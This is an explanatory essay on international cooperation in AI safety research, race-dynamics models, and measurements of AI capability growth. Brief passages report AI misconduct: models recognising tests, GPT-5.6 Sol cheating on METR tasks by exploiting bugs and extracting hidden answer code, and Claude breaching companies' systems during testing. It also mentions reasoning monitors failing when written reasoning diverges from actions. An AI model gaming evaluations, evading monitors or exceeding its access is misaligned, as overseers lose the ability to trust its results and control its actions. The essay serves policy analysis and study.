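# International coordination on AI safety research and whether human control can keep pace with AI capability

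## What the argument for shared safety research claims

International cooperation on AI safety research means that governments, companies and scientists in different countries share, divide up or jointly carry out technical work to prevent AI from causing serious harm. The usual argument for it is that AI systems are becoming more capable faster than people are learning to control them. Supporters say countries should share the research that would narrow this gap, because a failure in one country can harm others. Many scientists and heads of government now make similar arguments, as do some companies that build AI systems. Some critics doubt that control is falling behind, while others accept that it is but doubt that sharing research would help enough.

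### Frontier models and human control

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs, such as text or images, into outputs. Developers have it learn most of its rules from large amounts of data instead of writing them by hand, so they often cannot predict how it will behave. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI build such models in the United States, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba compete with them. The public knows these models mainly as chatbots, but companies increasingly run them as agents that plan and carry out tasks of many steps, creating files or acting on websites with little or no human supervision.

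AI safety research is technical work on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm. One branch, alignment, means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Other branches deal with evaluation (structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves), monitoring and security. All this work is supposed to protect human control, which is people's ability to understand, correct, restrict and stop an AI system, by whatever mix of methods. The methods can partly substitute for one another. For example, a badly aligned system may do little harm if people notice in time and can switch it off. Researchers often use "control" more narrowly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), an agenda that scientists from 13 countries helped to write, defines it as monitoring a finished system and intervening where needed.

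A case from the summer of 2026 gives an idea of what losing some control looks like in practice. OpenAI had trained a model for tasks that run over long periods, and had opened it to limited use inside the company. There the model failed in ways that the company's tests had not caught, as OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) recounts. OpenAI paused access. It then turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's alignment on long tasks, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing, before restoring limited access. A model that works for a long time has more chances to do something unwanted, and a test built for short tasks may end before the trouble begins. Better tests for long runs, had they existed, might have exposed the problem before anyone put the model to work. Any other company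 that trains a long-running model is likely to have the same hole in its tests, and at that point sharing becomes attractive. (The account is OpenAI's own, so the success of the repair rests on the company's word.)

### Coordination and collaboration

"Sharing research" can involve very different amounts of contact. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, divide cooperation into coordination and collaboration. In coordination, the parties acknowledge shared views or agree on common goals, then pursue them independently and in parallel. In collaboration, they pursue a shared goal jointly. The distinction is useful, although Bucknall and colleagues concede that scholars do not agree on how to use these terms.

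The argument's example of coordination is the 2024 Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 nations and the European Union reaffirmed a shared intent to guide AI so that it does good. The ministers did not set up any joint work to act on that intent. The argument's example of collaboration is a joint safety research and testing exercise by the American and British AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models and research their risks. The two institutes examined OpenAI's model o1 before its release, which required staff, access and a common plan.

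Countries could share a research agenda by agreeing on a list of open problems, each working on them at home and publishing what they find, or by putting money and people into a common laboratory. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, Gordon Goldstein of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, urges the leading AI firms to found and finance a joint security research platform, free from commercial interference. This is close to the common laboratory, but between companies rather than states. Much of the disagreement about whether rivals can cooperate without giving up too much depends on which of these arrangements people have in mind.

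### The argument step by step

Advocates rarely set the argument out in full. Put in order, it runs as follows.

1. The capability of frontier models is growing fast.
2. Methods of control do not improve automatically as capability grows.
3. Research on control is too small or too slow to make up the difference.
4. Safety knowledge found in one country helps the others.
5. Rivals can share that knowledge without unacceptable loss.
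6. Therefore countries should share a research agenda.

The least disputed step in the argument is probably that AI capability is growing fast, and the evidence is repeated measurements of what models can do. Casper and Mindermann report that new models have raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent. They also report that revenues from frontier models rose by more than 400 per cent in a year. People often cite commercial figures like this, but they are weaker evidence because revenue shows demand and only indirectly capability.

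The argument depends much more on the claim that control does not automatically keep pace with capability. Researchers can test this claim with controlled experiments, such as having a weaker overseer supervise a stronger system, and with records of what happens when companies deploy models. One reason to believe it is that some models have begun to show signs of recognising when they are being tested, which makes good results harder to trust. Another is that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety tests, and people may struggle to check the overseer. But the claim does not hold for every safety method. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the answers they prefer, makes models both safer and more useful. Bucknall and colleagues cite it as an example of a capability externality, a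 gain in what AI can do that arises as a side effect of safety research. Companies will develop such methods without prompting from governments because they are profitable.

Where safety and capability rise together, control improves more or less automatically, and a country that shares its safety methods also gives up some of its lead. The case for a shared agenda is therefore strongest for research that makes systems safer without making them much more capable, because companies have less reason to fund it and rivals have less reason to keep it secret.

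Counts of people, money and papers are the obvious evidence on whether research effort is too small. Goldstein puts the number of AI safety researchers worldwide at about 1,100, and contrasts it with a call from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, for hundreds of thousands. That gap does not establish how many would be enough. The ratio of safety spending to capability spending does not establish a shortfall either, since a car's brakes cost far less than its engine and may still be adequate. Showing a shortfall also requires evidence that particular problems remain unsolved because too little effort has gone into them, and for this, experts' judgement about priorities has to supplement the counts.

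Safety knowledge helps other countries partly because it is knowledge. A published test method is close to what economists call a public good, because everyone can benefit from it and one person's use leaves no less for others. Casper and Mindermann compare AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but collaborate on aviation safety information and standards, because an accident anywhere can frighten passengers everywhere. For the comparison to hold, the method has to work on the other country's systems, and somebody there has to use it. The second condition can fail, since Casper and Mindermann also judge that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. Evidence on whether shared findings change what people do has to come from past scientific projects and the record of cooperation so far. A country that benefits from everybody's research also has some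 reason to let the others pay for it, a separate problem that formal models address.

The remaining step in the argument is that rivals can share safety research without unacceptable loss. Whether they can depends heavily on what they share. Bucknall and colleagues name four dangers. Joint safety work might advance the world's most advanced AI capabilities, or help a rival catch up. It might expose secrets about other strategic technology. For example, a study of how AI could attack a country's digital infrastructure may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure. Joint work might also give a hostile partner the chance to do damage, such as by planting a backdoor in jointly built software. Evidence on this step can come from assessing each research area against these dangers, and from the history of security cooperation between hostile states, which shows which losses governments have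 accepted before.

Current US policy supports both protecting AI knowledge and sharing some of it. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that in mid-November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, which defines sensitive technology to include knowledge as well as goods and software. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) In the same week, American and Chinese officials were due to discuss how to warn each other of safety problems and how to share ways of testing advanced systems. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump,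 Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Officials on both sides therefore seem to accept that rivals can share something, but it is far less clear how much they would share and whether it would include research results.

Shared research also requires less of governments than shared rules do. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that at Shenzhen President Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while President Xi called for AI to remain under human control. A government can refuse global regulation and still exchange test methods because they don't oblige anyone to do anything, though this also limits what the exchange can achieve.

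### Three meanings of "keep pace"

Nearly everyone in this debate wants control to keep pace with capability. CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* quotes a post by Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development: "As AI capabilities advance, AI safety capabilities must advance alongside them." This statement is hard to disagree with, partly because it could mean at least three things.

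- Effort keeps pace if research on control grows as fast as capability does. Casper and Mindermann have this in mind when they call for more public and private investment in safety research.
- Methods keep pace if the techniques that work on today's models still work on the next one. The leaders of nine countries and nine companies who signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a text that the Government of the Netherlands has published, promised evaluation tools that "keep pace with advances in frontier model capabilities".
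- Institutions keep pace if companies and governments act before the next model is out. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland and the Prime Minister of Norway initiated, 22 leaders pass on the warning that development could "outpace our ability to manage emerging risks".

Any one of these can hold while another fails. If a country doubles its spending on safety research in a year when capability also doubles on some agreed index, its effort has kept pace. But its best safeguard might be a monitor that reads the step-by-step reasoning a model writes out before it acts. If the next model's written reasoning no longer matches what the model does, that safeguard stops working despite the larger budget.

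Real cases split in the same way. OpenAI's methods fell behind its long-running model, since the existing tests missed the failures, but the company reacted while the model was still in limited internal use. In the incidents that existing methods could have prevented, the problem was that organisations did not apply them. A shared research agenda can add effort and may improve methods, but it does little for a company that leaves a working safeguard off, or for a regulator that needs a year to respond to a model with a useful life of six months.

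No single kind of evidence can settle whether human control is keeping pace with AI capability. Budgets and staff numbers help measure effort, and experiments help show whether methods work. OpenAI's observation that tests for shorter tasks may miss the failures of longer ones is a small piece of field evidence about methods. The evidence about institutions is what companies and governments did, and when.

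### Two rival conclusions

Some people look at the same facts and conclude that competent engineering, secure test environments and existing law will be enough. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, has argued that the recent security incidents mainly reflect engineering failures. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, considers the bloc's AI Act sufficient for the risks from rogue systems. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (bdnews24, 2026) reports both views. This view has some merit. When Anthropic's model Claude breached three companies' systems during testing, a configuration error had given it internet access, according to CNA. Learning to check for such errors does not require an international research programme.

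Even the open letter that prompted the bdnews24 report, which Hinton and Bengio signed and LeCun did not, calls largely for known precautions: isolating advanced models from outside networks at first, putting them under independent oversight, and keeping a register of serious incidents. On these incidents, the two camps disagree less about technique than about whether companies will take the precautions voluntarily. They disagree more sharply about future models. LeCun could be right about what caused past failures, and ordinary precautions could still become inadequate if later models defeat ones that would have worked this year. Incident records alone cannot settle this, because they cover only existing models. Experiments that simulate a larger capability gap between overseer and system are more relevant.

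The opposite conclusion is that research cannot catch up unless somebody slows capability down. The campaign statement in Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* says that AI is advancing faster than people's ability to control it, and calls for a global slowdown through international agreements. More than 60 civil society organisations and experts have called for a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI, according to the headline of Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were also among those who called for a slower pace in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. The same article notes that neither the United States nor China joined the Call for Control, and that the call's text does not outright propose a slowdown.

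Those who want a slowdown can accept every premise about the gap and about sharing, but they deny that sharing would be enough. If capability advances at a rate *c*, methods of control advance at a rate *r*, and sharing speeds up the work on control by a fraction *s*, then control gains on capability only if *r*(1 + *s*) is greater than *c*. For example, if capability moves four steps a year and control moves two, sharing has to more than double the speed of control research. Increasing it by half would only make the gap widen more slowly. The two rates have no agreed common unit, so nobody can directly check whether the condition is met, but the inequality shows why evidence that sharing helps is not yet evidence that it helps enough.

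Sharing research could help countries slow down, so the two are not really alternatives. Countries that agreed to limit the development of frontier models would want to verify each other's compliance rather than rely on trust. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that checks on the use of specialised computing hardware could serve this purpose, but describe the methods as still at an early stage. Each side would be more likely to trust a method it had helped to develop.

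## What formal models say about rivals sharing safety research

Whether sharing safety research reduces danger depends partly on how rivals respond. A government may let other countries pay for the research, and a developer that receives a safer method may use it to move faster. Economists and political scientists study these responses with formal models, simplified games in which each player picks the action that serves it best, given what the others do. Most of the numbers in such models are illustrative, so the results are not forecasts. The models are still useful because building one requires stating its assumptions, which anyone can then change to see which conclusions hold.

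### Discovering a method and applying it

How much of a public good a group ends up with depends on how its members' contributions combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that economists had traditionally just added the contributions up, and described two other rules. If *x*ᵢ is what member *i* contributes and *X* is the amount that everyone can enjoy, the rules are:

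- Sum: *X* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + ... + *x*ₙ. Every country's cut in greenhouse gas emissions adds to the total cut.
- Best shot: *X* = the largest *x*ᵢ. If one country deflects an asteroid, everyone is safe, and a second attempt adds nothing.
- Weakest link: *X* = the smallest *x*ᵢ. Polio can spread again from the one country that failed to eradicate it.

If three countries contribute 2, 3 and 7, they get 12 under the sum rule, 7 under best shot and only 2 under weakest link. Barrett, in *Why cooperate?* (2007), sorts global public goods in much the same way, into aggregate efforts, single best efforts and weakest links. (The climate, asteroid and polio examples are among those he discusses in Carnegie Council's *Why Cooperate?* (2007).)

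Discovering a safety method is mostly a best-shot problem. If a laboratory in London works out how to detect a certain kind of deception in AI models and publishes the method, a laboratory in Beijing gains little by working it out again. The fit is imperfect, though. Safety research covers many separate problems, so countries that work on different ones do add to each other's efforts, and repeating an experiment elsewhere can catch mistakes.

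Applying a safety method is closer to a weakest-link problem, because a disaster that starts with one developer can harm everybody. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) links this to the "unilateralist's curse": even developers who try to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious of them may determine the outcome.

Suppose a safety method costs 7 to develop and is worth 5 to each of two countries, A and B. A country that paid for it alone would lose 2, so neither does, although the method is worth 10 to them together. If they split the cost equally, each pays 3.5 and gains 1.5. Both gain as long as each pays less than 5, so A's share can be anywhere between 2 and 5, and the two may haggle over it for a long time.

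The problem remains even if the method is cheaper. At a cost of 4, either country would gain 1 by paying for everything, but it would gain 5 if the other paid. A review of *Why Cooperate?* says that countries tend to undersupply single best efforts even when one country could gain by acting alone, because leaders would rather let another country that can afford it pay. This free riding is the main reason to expect too little safety research without some agreement on who pays.

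The example can be extended to include a third developer, C, which does not adopt the method, perhaps because it would slow C down. In this example, each developer has an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster that harms everyone, and the method cuts this to 1 per cent.

| Who applies the method | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 27.1% |
| A and B | 11.8% |
| A, B and C | 3.0% |

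Adoption by A and B alone still reduces risk, so this is not a pure weakest-link problem, but it achieves only about 63 per cent of the reduction that full adoption would bring. If full adoption is worth 5 to each of them, partial adoption is worth about 3.2. That is less than the 3.5 each has to pay, so the deal between A and B collapses. They would do better to include C, and each would be willing to spend up to 1.5 to get C to adopt. A shared research programme that ignores adoption can therefore fail even if the research succeeds.

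Theory predicts that people free-ride least when the weakest link decides the outcome, because slacking may lower their own result, and most when the best shot decides it. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found strong support for both predictions in experiments with people. Joint funding should therefore matter most for discovery, where the best shot decides the outcome. The result is less reassuring than it looks about adoption, where the weakest link decides, because an AI developer that skips a precaution may also overtake a rival, and ordinary public-goods games leave out that temptation.

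*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) takes a similar view of discovery, inferring that AI safety research is undersupplied without measuring the shortfall. It reasons that the research produces mostly ideas and software, which easily benefit others, and that exploratory work costs a lot before it yields anything. Besides public grants, the paper considers compulsory insurance through a body that the AI companies own jointly, which would in effect make them all pay into a common safety research venture. A national government could impose this on its own companies, but no authority can impose it on rival countries.

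### How a race erodes precautions

C refused the method for the sake of speed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far that motive could push developers. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

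A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ is how much skill matters compared with risk-taking, so when μ is large, a team gains little by skimping on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose all teams choose *s*, and one of them cuts its safety by a small amount ε.

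1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more than letting a rival win, so the team gains ε*se*/μ.
2. It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it now runs an extra disaster risk of ε. This costs it ε/*n*.
3. The gain and the cost balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), or at full safety if that number exceeds 1.

The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(*en*), which rises with the number of teams and with enmity. When teams can see each other's capabilities, the calculation changes. A leader that is ahead of the runner-up by Δ chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, so a close race is a dangerous one. Putting μ = 2 and *e* = 1 into the formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

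| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge raises the risk here because a team that knows it is weak sees that it can win only by taking risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind drops precautions to stay ahead. Neither pattern always holds. With μ = 5, *e* = 0.5 and teams that know only their own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 to 1.3 per cent, because only weak teams take risks in that case and a weak team rarely beats four others.

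In this model, sharing research could either lower or raise the risk. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that sharing discoveries and merging projects would reduce enmity, and halving enmity (*e*) cuts the risk for five ignorant teams from 60 per cent to 20 per cent. But scientists who work together also learn how close the other side is. Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, give reasons to worry less about this. A state that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability, and a state that learns it is far behind may give up the race. In their model, public information is less risky than private information, except in highly decisive races, where a small lead largely determines who wins.

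The effect of helping a weaker rival depends on how hostile the two sides are. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a laggard which is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not pursue a risky technology unless it catches up. A hostile and fairly capable laggard cuts corners to get ahead, so the shared risk falls if it catches up. People seem to behave somewhat like this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who lagged chose unsafe development more often, and participants also reacted to their opponent's last move. Someone playing a simplified game has far less at stake than the head of an AI company, but the experiment suggests that the laggard's temptation is not just a product of the models' assumptions.

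### When developers spend a safety gain on speed

If every AI developer receives research that makes its systems safer, developers may respond by taking more risk, just as drivers with seatbelts may drive a little faster. Economists call this risk compensation. AI developers have an extra reason to take more risk because they are competing. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains the problem with a model by Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe, in which each developer chooses from a range of possible systems and the more capable ones are also riskier. A shared breakthrough makes every system in the range safer, but developers then move to more capable and riskier systems to beat their rivals, which can cancel the whole safety gain.

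A small change to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, which they do not make themselves, shows how this can happen. Let a shared method remove a fraction *m* of whatever disaster risk remains after a team's own precautions. The same balancing of gain and cost now gives a success probability of (1 − *m*)μ/(*en*), for as long as teams take any precautions at all. With two teams, no information, μ = 1 and *e* = 1, the results are:

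| Remaining risk that the method removes | Disaster risk if teams did not react | Precautions the teams choose | Disaster risk after they react |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0.50 | 50% |
| 20% | 40% | 0.25 | 60% |
| 33% | 33% | 0 | 67% |
| 50% | 25% | 0 | 50% |
| 80% | 10% | 0 | 20% |

A weak safety method makes skipping precautions less dangerous, so the teams skip more of them. Once they have none left to skip, any further improvement in the method lowers the risk. Modeling Cooperation considers a rise in risk highly unlikely in practice, because it requires a method that works at every level of performance and a particular rule for deciding the winner, both of which the example assumes. A partial loss of the method's benefit is much more plausible.

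If the shared method instead reduces what precautions take off a team's score by a quarter, so that the score is *c* − 0.75*s*, the same two teams raise their safety from 0.50 to 0.67 and the risk falls from 50 to 33 per cent. Faster testing is roughly this kind of method, while a last-resort way to contain a misbehaving system is more like the one in the table. On this reasoning, rivals benefit more from sharing methods that speed up careful work than from sharing methods that limit the harm from careless work.

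Safety gains also last when developers are already going as fast as they can, a limit Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary. It concludes that small safety improvements may help most when developers care little about safety. Stafford and colleagues find something similar for states. Beyond a certain level of safety, further improvements always reduce risk, and bitter enemies reach that level sooner because it takes less to make them deploy the most dangerous versions.

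Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, roughly estimates how much of the benefit of better safety research is lost when laboratories respond by racing faster. In the model, three laboratories race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At first, each puts half its computing power into capability research, the race takes 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent, a figure Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. If safety research yielded 25 per cent more knowledge per month and the laboratories kept to their old speed, the risk would fall to 63 per cent. Instead, they raise the share of computing power used for capability research to 61 per cent, and the risk falls only to 66 per cent. Across the higher yields Gan tried, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 per cent of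 the reduction in risk.

Gan does not model the sharing of safety findings, but a method that reached all three laboratories would probably raise their yields in much the same way. If racing cancels 30 per cent of the gain, the original gain must be about 1.4 times the reduction in risk that people want. Racing also means that control research cannot treat capability's rate of advance, *c*, as fixed, because sharing can speed up both *r* and *c*.

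The laboratories in Gan's model race mainly because there is a reward for finishing first, and sharing safety findings doesn't remove that reward. Publishing capability findings would, because no laboratory could get ahead if all of them published everything immediately. Each would then bear all of the danger its own research added, and they would slow to the pace that is best for them as a group. In practice, publication is late and incomplete and reaches foreign rivals, so immediate, full publication is a benchmark that a government would be unlikely to adopt as policy.

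Fudenberg and Koh get a more hopeful result in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). Their model comes closest to representing shared safety research, because one safety threshold protects both firms. The threshold rises at a fraction *g* of the firms' top speed, and disaster can strike only while the more advanced firm is above it. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, so if both race, both profits grow at α − β. Keeping to the threshold lowers that growth rate by (1 − *g*)(α − β). If the disaster rate above the threshold is constant, joint restraint is worth at least as much as joint racing when the disaster rate is at least as large as this reduction.

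Suppose α − β is 5 per cent a year. If safety moves at a fifth of top speed, restraint is worthwhile when the disaster rate is at least 4 per cent a year; at four-fifths of top speed, 1 per cent is enough. Faster safety progress favours restraint because firms give up less by holding back, but it does not guarantee restraint. At intermediate disaster rates, racing and restraint are both equilibria, and each firm may race because it expects the other to. If risk rises linearly with distance above the threshold, even safety progress close to top speed does not eliminate the racing equilibrium.

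The difference from Gan's result comes largely from how each model treats danger. Fudenberg and Koh's model has a threshold below which development carries no risk, so firms can settle on a safe speed, and better safety research raises that speed. Gan's model has no such threshold, and a safer world only reduces the downside of going faster. Which model is more realistic probably depends on the research. A shared test that reliably separates safe AI systems from dangerous ones would create something like Fudenberg and Koh's threshold, while a method that makes all systems somewhat less risky would not.

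None of these models lets the rivals decide whether to share safety research. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a decision to share, but the sharing is of technology in general. The leader shares some discoveries, and in return the laggard stays out of one kind of dangerous research. Paying the laggard money instead would work less well, because it would fall further behind until it could no longer threaten to rejoin the race, and the leader would then stop paying. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to make that threat. When the rewards of winning are high, the bargain works only if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small.

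This makes it harder to bargain with safety research. A leader can most easily give away a method that adds nothing to capability, but such a method does not help the laggard stay in the race. The leader would have to offer something else as well, or the laggard would have to value safety for its own sake.

### Relaxing the assumptions

Most of the international models treat each state as a single player. But Bucknall and colleagues note that companies and academics often cooperate across borders for reasons that have little to do with their governments' rivalry. American and Chinese researchers work together more than researchers from any other pair of countries. This cooperation reduces the free-rider problem in discovery, because some people will do and publish the research whatever their governments decide. Having several companies in one country makes adoption harder, because a government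 that signs an agreement may still have to get them all to comply while they race against each other. In Gan's model, going from two laboratories to three raises the share of computing power that each devotes to capability research from 11 to 50 per cent.

Binding only one company would not be enough. When a single laboratory in Gan's model slows to the jointly best pace, the other two cut their capability share only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the fall in risk is 27 per cent of what a rule for all three would achieve. Jensen and colleagues (2023) find in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* that subsidising safety-conscious developers does not reliably promote safety either when their competitors are nearly as safety-conscious. The weakest-link conclusion therefore still holds, and is probably stronger, when models no longer treat each state as a single player.

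The assumption of a single winner is more doubtful for commercial AI, where several companies can sell competing models. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams share a fixed market benefit in proportion to their speed, and a team that ignores precautions may be found out and lose its customers. If skipping precautions makes one of two teams twice as fast, that team takes two-thirds of the market instead of half. But if its chance of exposure is above 25 per cent, its expected share falls below half, and it would do better to be careful even before counting the risk of disaster, though the cost of precautions would raise that threshold. Shared evaluation methods could raise the chance of exposure, a benefit that winner-take-all models leave out.

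Laboratories race less when there is no single winner, but they still race. In Gan's model, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 per cent when the prize is half as sensitive to arrival dates, and to 12 per cent when arrival dates do not matter. A rule that binds everyone would bring it to 6 per cent. The gap between 12 and 6 per cent exists because each laboratory still counts only its own share of the danger it creates.

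The claim that knowing more about rivals is dangerous is the least robust. It comes from a model in which teams choose once and cannot react. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms respond to each other over time, and hidden capabilities make restraint harder because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms that face a high risk of disaster want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. If they cannot observe each other well, they enter a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that the other will give way first. Research on verification therefore has a value that research on safer AI models does not, because it helps rivals observe each other.

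Finally, nearly all these models assume that safety reduces speed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts that safer designs can reduce performance, but adds that research can shrink this loss and that some designs may improve both safety and performance. Designs that improve both would mostly remove the weakest-link problem, but some risk compensation would remain. Modeling Cooperation expects some whenever a safety improvement also lets developers reach higher performance, though probably less than when they have a lot of unused room to speed up.

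Extra revenue also changes the incentive to free ride. If the method that costs 7 and is worth 5 to each country also brought its owner 3 in extra revenue, it would be worth 8 to its owner, and either country would pay for it alone. But that country would then have a reason not to share the method, at least if the rival's gain came at its expense.

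## Counts of people, money and papers set against capability growth

Race models take the growth rates of AI capability and safety research as given. Researchers have tried to measure both, and by nearly every count capability is growing faster. But the measurements use different units, and some of the counts are poor.

### The length of task that AI can complete

The best-known measure of capability growth is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. It comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation:

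1. METR hires experts to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and takes the average (geometric mean) of their successful times as the length of each task.
2. An AI agent attempts every task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task, and reads off the length at which that chance is 50 per cent.

The experts have about five years' experience on average but start each task without prior context, so a two-hour task is roughly what a new employee could do in two hours. The horizon does not measure how long an AI system can run by itself, and agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people. Nor does it mean that a system has a 50% chance of completing every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and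 three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR used to estimate that time horizons doubled every seven months. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons* (2026) put recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with threefold a year before 2024. The same analysis forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027.

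By then, relatively few tasks in METR's revised suite defeated the latest models, as its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) conceded. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, there are too few failures to show at what task length its success rate falls, so the estimate of its time horizon becomes very uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but Cotra (2026), who works at METR, points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite.

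Cheating also makes capability harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model exploited bugs and used forbidden shortcuts more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored runs in which it cheated.

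METR responded to the ceiling with longer and more open-ended tasks, and published the results on 20 November 2026. The full title of the report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task length still doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If so, the slowdown has not arrived yet. In January, Cotra predicted that task length would most likely be 24 hours at the end of 2026 and gave a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40, though she was forecasting results on the old suite.

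Models did much worse at tasks that need judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which works best where a computer can check them.

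Real work is also harder than the test tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates from the company's internal measurements that in October 2026 its agents, working alone, completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Those tasks are much shorter than a working week. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes that the famous charts greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He finds that the length of tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI at an 80 per cent success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations from METR's data predict.

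Naam is right about the level of capability, but less clearly right about its growth. In March, OpenAI's agents completed 23 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks. In October, they completed 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks. At that modest success rate, task length therefore more than doubled in seven months. Reliability seems to be growing more slowly than task length. Both matter for human control, because a model that succeeds one time in three can still do damage but cannot yet replace the people who supervise it.

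### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI helps to build better AI, capability growth could accelerate. Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. According to Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which cites the company's system card (the safety document that accompanies a release), OpenAI has also classed GPT-6.2 Astra as its first released model to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI set that threshold and judged whether the model met it.

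Anthropic let a METR team spend 11 weeks at the company between August and October 2026 and interview roughly 15 employees. The team's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is probably the best evidence so far on how fast a leading developer is progressing. Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). The measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI created to combine scores from many benchmarks into one number.

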